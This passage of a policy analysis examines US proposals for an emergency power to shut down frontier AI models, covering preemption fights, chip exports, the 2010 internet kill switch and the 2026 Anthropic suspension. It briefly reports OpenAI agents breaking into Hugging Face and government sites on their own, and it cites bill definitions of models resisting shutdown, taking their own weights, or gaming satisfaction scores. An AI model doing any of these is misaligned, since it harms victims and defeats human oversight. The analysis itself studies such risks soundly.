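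On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

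But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The governments had not yet agreed on how the incident channel would work.

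It is too early to say whether China would accept a restraint like the one in the House bills, but China does not seem to be the side refusing to discuss one. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the Chinese side had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Beijing may simply want its rival to have more rules, but the incident channel would still be more useful if Washington had a shutdown power. If China warned that an American model was attacking its hospitals, a US official without that power might only be able to ask the company to stop it.

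### The chips that Commerce approved for China

The administration's record on chips is a good test of how much weight it gives to the race. Frontier models need huge numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. The Washington Stand reported that Trump argued in late 2025 that without one federal AI standard in place of state laws, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". A few weeks later, on 8 December, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

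In January the Commerce Department put the change into a rule, under which it would review applications to sell the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and by 11 May the department had approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Mast released the records in November, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

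None of the approved chips had shipped by May, partly because Beijing had told buyers to pause orders, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore did little to help Chinese developers, but not because Washington had decided to protect its lead.

The administration said the sales would strengthen national security. Supporters argue that Chinese companies that depend on American chips will buy fewer from Huawei, leaving it less money to develop competing ones. This strategy for winning the race may be sincere, and even correct. But anyone who thinks the American lead can survive the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips should find it hard to argue that a temporary order to one company would destroy it. Chips seem to matter far more than such an order would. Tom's Hardware noted that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed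 releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

Some of the same officials have both backed measures meant to help the US compete with China and allowed chip sales to China. The conservative activist Mike Davis, quoted in Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, said Howard Lutnick was among those pressing in 2025 for a moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters considered essential for competing with China. Davis was campaigning against the moratorium, so he isn't a neutral witness. Lutnick's department later approved the chips. In November it tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, but that week Trump suggested that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

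Congress has been more consistent. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), Mast said in June that the United States could maintain and extend its lead by keeping its chips from China. Lau and colleagues reported that by late November both Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. Members of both parties evidently care about the race, and the chip case is no reason to doubt their sincerity.

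Concern about the race with China does not necessarily explain why Congress has not passed a shutdown power. A member can consistently vote both to keep chips from China and to let an official stop a rogue American model. Cruz, who has made the race argument as prominently as anyone in Congress, spent part of September working on the Senate bill that probably included a power to block unsafe models. He would have had little reason to take part if he thought any such power would hand the race to China.

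The argument has probably had more influence on the president than on the details of any bill. It gives him a patriotic reason to reject all limits, and it gives Republicans who would rather not oppose him a reason to wait.

### When a shutdown order would protect the lead

The race argument can also support an emergency power. American models are valuable to foreign governments, which might steal them or turn them against American systems. An official who could quickly stop a compromised model might prevent some of the damage.

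The argument about theft is the weaker half of this case. A spy who copies a model's weights can run the copy abroad, where no American order can be enforced. A shutdown might stop the thief from taking more, but it could not undo the theft. Theft by outsiders is also not a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, although a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights would be.

The bill could do a little more against distillation. It would require companies to be able to suspend accounts that the homeland security secretary identified as likely to break the law or the model's terms of service. Those terms often forbid customers from training competing models on the model's outputs. But the secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, and distillation is not one either.

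A shutdown order would be much more useful against a model that was attacking American systems from its developer's own servers. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, several US government websites and an Australian government portal, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Those agents were acting on their own. If a foreign intelligence service instead hijacked a model that thousands of American companies relied on, its developer might hesitate to switch it off and lose the revenue, and the government would have a strong interest in forcing it to.

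An adversary could also provoke an incident in the hope that Washington would use the power to shut down a leading American model. The requirement that an order be proportionate gives some protection, because the secretary could suspend only the attacker's accounts.

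## Preemption of state law as the price of a federal statute

Politicians who invoke the race with China often use it to argue for preempting state AI laws. In June 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. She was supporting the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan whose safety provisions later became the FRONTIER Act.

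The link between preemption and a federal shutdown power is political, since Congress could create the power without displacing any state law. The White House and the technology trade groups want Congress to override state AI laws, while safety advocates want it to put binding duties on developers, and some of them also want an emergency power. Neither side has had the votes to pass its half alone, so each can block the other's half until it gets what it wants.

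A broad enough federal ban on state AI laws would also stop any state from creating its own shutdown power. If Congress passed the ban without creating a federal power, no official in the country could have one.

### Floors and ceilings

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and Congress can choose how much state law to displace. For example, states may require employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage, but they generally can't require a nutrition label that differs from the federal one.

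For frontier models, the most important state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If a federal law set only a floor, developers would still have to follow any stricter rules in those states, so they would gain little of the uniformity they want. If it set a ceiling, developers would have one set of rules, but states could not add stricter ones if Congress had set the duties too low.

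### How a deal can fail

A simple game shows how both sides can want a federal law and still not get one. The scores in the table are invented, and they measure how much better or worse each outcome would be than the present situation, in which states keep their laws and Congress imposes no duties.

| Outcome | Industry and White House | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| **No federal law** | 0 | 0 |
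| **Compromise: federal duties with a ceiling** | +2 | +1 |
| **Federal duties with a floor** | −1 | +3 |
| **Ceiling without federal duties** | +4 | −3 |

Both sides would gain from the compromise, but each will refuse it if it expects to do better by waiting. Suppose the advocates think waiting has a 60% chance of producing a floor, a 10% chance of producing a ceiling without duties and a 30% chance of producing nothing. Waiting is then worth 1.5 to them (0.6 × 3 − 0.1 × 3), more than the 1 they would get from the compromise. Suppose the industry side swaps the first two odds, giving a ceiling without duties a 60% chance and a floor a 10% chance. Waiting is then worth 2.3 to that side (0.6 × 4 − 0.1 × 1), more than the 2 it would get from the compromise. Both sides would therefore refuse, and no law would pass.

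The two sides can't both be right about the odds. If they agreed on them, at least one side would prefer to settle and could offer the other better terms. Deadlock is therefore most likely when each side can plausibly expect events to go its way, such as before an election or while lawsuits are pending.

The game models each side as more united than it is. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, might well prefer a federal floor to no federal law, and some unions would reject a ceiling no matter what duties came with it.

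Distrust makes a deal even harder. A ban on state laws can take effect as soon as the president signs it, but federal duties often require officials to write and enforce rules. Advocates who doubt that the administration would do so have reason to give the promised duties less weight.

### The attempts of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium imposed no safety duties on developers in return. If it had become law, states probably could not have created a power to shut down AI systems until 2035.

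The bill went through budget reconciliation, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate and Democrats could not filibuster it. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, its leading Senate supporter, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Still, Republicans could not pass a bare ban on state laws even when they needed no Democratic votes.

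Republican leaders tried again late in the year through the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, but that attempt also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts. The leaders of both parties normally have to agree to attach a measure to that bill, and they did not agree on preemption.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and he cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. Roll Call reported that he also asked Kratsios and Sacks to draft a national standard for Congress to adopt, with exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own purchases of AI.

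An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued within days. The administration can still sue states, withhold money from them and claim that existing federal law overrides theirs. The Federal Trade Commission tried the last of these in July 2026, when it sought comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

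After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because legislators had postponed the original law in 2025 and were already arguing over how to change it. Still, the episode gave companies reason to hope they could get rid of other state laws without accepting federal duties in exchange.

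### The 2026 proposals

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection", while Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), praised its urgency about American leadership. The White House was asking for something close to a federal limit on state regulation with no federal duties attached.

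The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. Those duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

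Trahan's office listed the state laws that the draft would preempt, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. Her office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Mollenkamp pointed out in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the draft itself did not distinguish this from preempting them.

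*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Unions, civil liberties groups and most safety advocates opposed its preemption clause, though not all for the same reason. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, told MeriTalk that any attempt to tie states' hands was unacceptable. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected instead that the draft offered too little protection in exchange for preemption, saying a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", Mollenkamp reported.

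Lieu's position was closer to Steinhauser's. He helps to lead House Democrats' commission on AI, which said on the day the draft was released that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. Lieu later said that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency but that Congress had to build a consensus first. He told Roll Call that his commission would give Hakeem Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year, ready "for when Democrats are in control next year" (*Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026). This fits the game's prediction for a side that expects better terms after an election, and the election did go his party's way.

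Republican leaders did not embrace the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favoured preemption but told Roll Call that he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for an AI bill. He did not say how long preemption should last or which laws it should cover.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives with a narrower clause. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, apply general laws to developers and set rules for their own agencies. Unlike the June freeze, Section 9(b) has no end date.

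The word "new" could be read in two ways. If it refers to obligations that states create after the federal act, SB 53 would survive, because it is already in force. But much of SB 53 could be preempted if "new" means anything beyond what the federal act requires. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) supports the second reading, since it describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. A court might still adopt the first reading based on the ordinary meaning of the text.

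The preemption clause would also protect anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties replacing state law would apply only to developers above the bill's computing threshold. A state could not require a developer just below that threshold to disclose its catastrophic risks, and federal law would not. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation, which would release more developers from federal duties without returning any power to the states.

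Large developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal safety plans, while section 9 has no delay. If the clause displaced SB 53 at once, a developer might also spend most of that year with no legal duty to publish a plan.

In return for preemption, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports that developers make under the act, and could sue developers for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But they would be enforcing duties set by Congress and could not add their own.

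None of section 9's three areas covers orders to suspend a model, so a state could apparently give one of its own officials the power to shut a model down, although a court might find that this conflicted with the commerce secretary's power. The secretary's emergency power does not depend on section 9, and Congress could pass it alone. The sponsors put the two in one bill to win a majority. They may have added the emergency power late, since Mollenkamp's detailed summary of the June draft does not mention one.

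### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, a little over two weeks after the election, Trahan published an outline that turned section 9(b) into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal act would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. Less than six months earlier, she had co-written a three-year freeze. Her party was now about to take the House, so she no longer needed to concede as much to win Republican support.

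Obernolte had not endorsed the change by the end of November. Roll Call reported that in January he had told Kratsios there should be "a federal lane" and "a state lane", with Congress deciding which subjects belonged only to Washington. A floor reserves no subject for Washington alone, so it conflicts with both his general view and the deal he made in July.

It would also be hard to apply. One state might require more detailed safety plans but allow more time to report an incident, and the outline does not specify whether such a law is more or less protective than the federal one. If courts had to compare each provision separately, developers could spend years in litigation without knowing which rules to follow.

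### What differing state laws cost

The main industry estimate comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In November 2025, he estimated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law.

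About $561 billion of the $600 billion, or 94%, is extra tax revenue rather than money that companies would save on compliance. The estimate assumes that state laws slow the adoption of AI, that faster adoption would make the economy more productive, and that the government would collect more tax as a result. Wagener supplied the assumptions about adoption and productivity himself. If state laws slowed adoption half as much as he assumed, the extra revenue would shrink by roughly half.

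The estimate is also a poor guide to the bills in Congress. Wagener considered displacing state AI laws in general, but section 9(b) would mainly affect a handful of frontier-safety laws, which apply to a few very large companies. Requiring those companies to publish safety plans probably does little to slow AI adoption by hospitals or shops.

Schruers made a better argument at a panel on 1 December. He pointed to state laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it, and warned that such conflicts hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company can't solve a real contradiction by spending more on lawyers, and may have to leave a state. But section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would let states keep their age-verification rules, so the Act would not resolve the conflict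 he described.

State laws on frontier AI safety tend to differ without contradicting each other. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. A developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. The burden of compliance would grow if dozens of states wrote their own definitions and audit rules, which is a fair reason to want one federal law before they do.

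### The states' objection

Two hundred and three state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on 16 June opposing the three-year freeze in the June draft. They warned that technology companies would "weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures", according to Broadband Breakfast.

They worried that courts would have trouble separating the development of a model from its use. Suppose a state requires chatbots not to encourage self-harm. The state would say that it is regulating a product in use. The developer could answer that it can comply only by training the model differently, so the law regulates development and the freeze forbids it. Even if the developer eventually lost, the state might be unable to enforce its law during the case.

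Section 9(b) largely avoids this problem because it names three subjects and expressly protects state laws on harm to minors. The letter's argument is therefore much weaker against the FRONTIER Act than against the draft its signatories were discussing.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, signed the letter and raised another objection at the December panel. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Keith reports this as a criticism of the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year limit comes from the June draft. The objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act, because its ban on state obligations would last until Congress repealed it.

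Fiefia also said states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud and leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. That is close to the division in section 9. Yet he plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, much of which section 9(b) would block. His position makes sense if he would leave catastrophic risks to Congress only once it had dealt with them. Butler, on the same panel, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. If it did, a federal floor and a federal ceiling would differ little at first, but only a floor would let states respond to risks Congress had missed.

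### Whether the bill without preemption has moved faster

The two House bills with an emergency power were introduced on the same day, but only the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law. If preemption were the main obstacle to a shutdown power, the other bill, from Lieu and Moran, should have moved faster.

Both bills are still in committee. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. The hearing Obernolte wanted in November does not appear to have taken place.

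Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act may have lost Republican votes by leaving out preemption, and the lists of sponsors give this some support. Three of the six original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which has a preemption clause, were Republicans, including Houchin, who praised the June draft for replacing the patchwork of state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act has attracted hardly any Republican sponsors. The preemption clause may explain the difference, but so may Obernolte's standing in his party or the FRONTIER Act's protections for developers, which the AI Kill Switch Act lacks.

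The FRONTIER Act still offered a ceiling on state regulation in the summer, but it stayed in committee until Trahan began to rewrite it. This suggests that preemption alone was not enough to win Republican votes, though the comparison is less reliable because the two bills went to different committees.

Preemption has had a clearer effect on the broader bills. It turned unions and safety groups against the June draft, and it has now separated Trahan from the Republican whose support made her bill bipartisan. It can't explain why Congress created no shutdown power in 2023 or 2024, when there were hardly any state laws on frontier models to preempt.

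## Distrust of the power, and the view that it is not needed

Some critics without a commercial or partisan motive oppose a shutdown power because they fear that officials would abuse it or that it would fail in a real emergency. Others worry less about abuse but see no need for a new law, because they believe the government can already stop a dangerous model or that companies will do so themselves.

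### How officials could misuse the power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has raised both objections to the AI Kill Switch Act. He told Reason that a government kill switch over any information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused".

The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario gives him some support. Under the text before the U.S. Congress, a model meets the definition by pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Suppose a shop's AI agent starts giving customers refunds they aren't owed, because refunds raise its satisfaction scores. Nobody intended that goal, so the homeland security secretary could call it a covered incident even if the shop had lost only a few hundred dollars. Interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down is also a covered incident, no matter who interferes, so a disgruntled employee could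 apparently cause one even if the model worked as intended.

The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a national shutdown over some bad refunds. But a secretary could still use a trivial incident to threaten a company with an order. The sponsors could reduce this risk by adding a minimum level of harm to the definition. The FRONTIER Act sets such a minimum, although officials would have to predict the harm instead of measuring it.

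Under either bill, an order would bind the company before it could argue its case to a judge. Most emergency powers work this way. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX without a trial, and a shutdown power that required one would be useless against a model that was attacking hospitals. The AI Kill Switch Act also seems to let the appeals court suspend an order while it considers the case, since the bill provides only that a petition to the secretary does not suspend the order.

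Customers would have less protection than the developer. The bill gives an express right to go to court only to the company that received the order, so a hospital that lost its software would depend on the developer to appeal. The public might also learn little about the secretary's reasons. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report, and freedom of information laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit.

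Customers experienced some of this disruption in June, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised businesses to search their sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents for links to the two models. Some systems might have been using them only because they adopted each new model automatically. Customers could still switch to Anthropic's older models, so a shutdown of everything a developer offered would be much more disruptive.

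The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the risk of disruption at the wrong stage. The secretary would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on off-switches, but not when issuing an emergency order. An order need only be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a secretary could weigh the danger from the model without considering the danger of switching it off. Switching it off might weaken defences, because security teams use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

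### Whether it would work

Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face breach supports his view, because OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely culprits until at least a week after the attack. The power would be more useful against a model that kept misbehaving for weeks, or a developer that knew about a problem and would not act.

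He also warns that the law would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies satisfy the government's requirements and do no more. This is a reasonable worry about the off-switch duty, which sets a standard that every covered company must meet. It is a much weaker objection to the emergency power, which sets no standard. A legal minimum also need not stop companies from competing on safety, since carmakers advertise crash protection well beyond what the law requires.

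Supporters, by contrast, predict that off-switches would help developers commercially. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who could stop their agents would win customers in higher-stakes markets. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build off-switches, which weakens the case for requiring them but not the case for the emergency power, since a company might build a good switch and then refuse to use it.

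### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

Congress has had a similar argument before. In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut independent, Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare an emergency during a cyber attack on the country's most vital systems, such as the electricity grid, and order their owners to take protective measures.

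The sponsors wanted to fill a gap in the law. In a simulated cyber attack that February, Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general, had played the attorney general and repeatedly warned that no settled law defined what the president could tell private companies to do. The Department of Homeland Security thought it might be able to use Section 706 of the Communications Act, the 1934 provision on closing or taking over communications networks. But it was unclear whether Section 706 allowed orders milder than closing or taking over a network, or orders to companies outside communications, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010).

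Critics called the bill an "internet kill switch". The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and other groups asked the sponsors for stronger protections for speech and privacy, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011). The day before the markup, the sponsors argued in a fact sheet, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), that the bill would make a president less likely to use the much broader power in Section 706. The committee recommended that the Senate pass the bill, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

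In late January 2011, Hosni Mubarak's government shut down most of Egypt's internet and mobile networks in response to mass protests. Critics of the American bill pointed to Egypt as a warning (Defense One, *'Kill switch' debate flares up following Egypt unrest*, 2011). According to a Common Dreams article (2011), the bill defined an emergency vaguely and lacked effective checks.

Lieberman, Collins and Carper condemned Mubarak's internet shutdown on 1 February and promised to prohibit anything like it. On 17 February they introduced a new version of their bill, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. Riddell (2011) reported that it was almost identical to the old one, except that it barred the president from shutting down the internet and let owners challenge in federal court the designation of their systems as critical infrastructure. Lieberman complained that "kill switch" had become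 the "death panels" of the cybersecurity debate, a reference to a false claim about President Obama's health care law (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Lieberman, Collins, Carper Introduce Bill to Address Serious Cyber Security Threats*).

The new version never became law. In 2012 Lieberman and Collins tried again with a bill on security standards that left out the emergency power. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and it twice fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Reason says the kill switch was dropped partly because people feared giving the government so much control over the internet, which seems right. But the bill failed even without that power, so distrust was only one obstacle.

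The table compares the 2010 bill with the AI Kill Switch Act. Some of its details come from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman, Collins, Carper Statement on Cybersecurity*, in which the 2010 bill's sponsors responded to Egypt's internet shutdown.

| | 2010 bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An ongoing or imminent attack that would cause a national or regional catastrophe | A covered incident that has occurred |
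| **Time limit** | 30 days, renewable; Congress must approve anything beyond 120 days | None |
| **Limit on orders** | "Least disruptive means feasible" | Proportionate to the incident |
| **Congress** | Notice before the emergency begins, or as soon as possible afterwards | A report after the order, with no deadline |
| **Company's response** | May propose other security measures | May ask the secretary to reconsider |
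| **Free speech** | No action that would violate the First Amendment | No provision |

The AI Kill Switch Act has fewer safeguards than the 2010 bill, which civil-liberties groups thought had too few. The newer bill's trigger is also much easier to meet. The 2010 bill's trigger was tied to a national or regional catastrophe, which the Department of Homeland Security then took to involve factors such as more than 2,500 deaths or $25 billion in first-year economic losses. Both figures are 250 times those in the AI Kill Switch Act, though the 2010 bill would have let the president act before the harm occurred.

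### How far the comparison holds

In both cases the sponsors argued that a precise new law would be safer than a vague old one. Lieberman's group meant Section 706, and Lieu's office meant export law. The earlier dispute also shows that careful drafting may matter little once people have settled on a frightening name for a bill. Lieu and Moran chose the name themselves, presumably because voters like the idea of an off-switch for AI. But the name could quickly become a liability if a foreign government shut down chatbots during a protest, as it did when Egypt shut down the internet in 2011.

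The analogy is weaker in other respects. People who lose the internet have no substitute, while customers of a suspended model can usually switch to another company's. Orders under the 2010 bill would have gone to the victims of an attack, such as electricity companies, but an AI shutdown order would normally go to the company whose own product caused the problem. Experts doubted in 2011 that anyone could switch off the American internet, but Anthropic showed in June that an AI model can be switched off.

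In 2011, Lieberman and Collins responded to distrust by promising never to shut down the internet, which had not been their aim. Lieu and Moran also can't make that kind of promise about AI models, because they want the government to be able to shut one down, but they could copy the 2010 bill's time limits and its protection for speech.

Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what an AI model produces. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the customer suing over the June directive argues that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Constitution would limit the secretary whether or not a bill mentioned it, but a clause forbidding orders based on the political views in a model's outputs would be a sensible precaution because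 the administration already sets ideological standards for the models it buys.

### What legislators made of the government's conduct

The fear that an official might punish a disfavoured company became much less hypothetical in 2026. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court when Lutnick sent his letter in June.

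Lutnick made the June decision under export control law, and the Pentagon had no known part in it. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyberattack abilities. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out.

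David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, defended the government, saying that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Outsiders have had trouble judging who is right because, by Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials described their evidence only verbally.

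The process also had few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House hearing in July that the decision had not gone through review by other agencies and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, according to PYMNTS. He dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported. Those commitments may have been worthwhile, but the bargain shows how an official who can suspend a product can extract promises that no law requires. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave room for similar bargaining because it has no rule for when an order must end.

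Members of both parties objected. On 18 June Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin asked Lutnick for his legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether rival companies should expect similar treatment (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, 2026). At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

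Five weeks after that letter, Lieu and Obernolte each introduced their emergency-power bills. The administration's conduct evidently made these members warier of improvised powers but also keener on a statute. Meeks's complaint suggests a similar preference, since he wanted transparent rules that apply to everyone.

Other members may have drawn the opposite lesson without saying so. The FRONTIER Act would give its power to the commerce secretary, who sent the June letter, and the homeland security secretary also serves at Trump's pleasure. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so Democrats who saw the letter as retaliation would have good reason to hesitate before giving his cabinet more power. This explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it, since no Democrat appears to have publicly opposed either bill on this ground.

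Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei published an essay saying that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein notes. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and expiry dates provide some of that protection, while the AI Kill Switch Act provides much less.

### Why a substitute weakens demand for a law

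In September, Trump argued that no new law was needed, claiming that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. Kessler had told the House hearing in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process in Trump's June executive order.

A legislator can consider these measures imperfect and still see little reason to pass a law, because passing one takes time and political favours, and the measures reduce its expected benefit. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance each year of an incident that calls for a shutdown, and that the company involved would stop on its own nine times out of ten. A legal power would then matter in only about one year in 200. If the legislator thought companies would stop only half the time, it would matter in one year in 40.

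This reasoning can mislead, because companies are probably least willing to stop when a model is most valuable to them or when they dispute that it is dangerous. A good record in easy cases is therefore weak evidence of how they would act in hard ones. Substitutes also let a member of Congress claim that the government has dealt with the problem, which may appeal to Republicans who would rather not contradict Trump.

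### Whether the substitutes could compel a company within hours

The general emergency statutes are poorly suited to an American company serving American customers. The gap that the Senate committee found in Section 706 in 2010 still exists for AI developers, because closing a communications network is very different from ordering one company to suspend one model.

Export control has worked once. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21pm on a Friday and had disabled both models by midnight. But Anthropic chose to comply even though it disagreed, and a less cooperative company could have challenged the letter in court on several grounds. The Harvard Law Review points out that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, but his letter covered every foreigner. In January the House had also passed a bill to bring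 foreign remote access to controlled technology under export rules, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

Even a valid export order would not cover some emergencies. It restricts foreigners' access to a model, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents from attacking Hugging Face.

Trump's June order on testing before release can't compel anyone. He had cut a planned review period from 90 days to 30 after industry leaders complained that it would slow them down, according to the R Street Institute. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler pointed back to export controls. If a company refuses to take part, the government would therefore have to rely on the same doubtful legal power.

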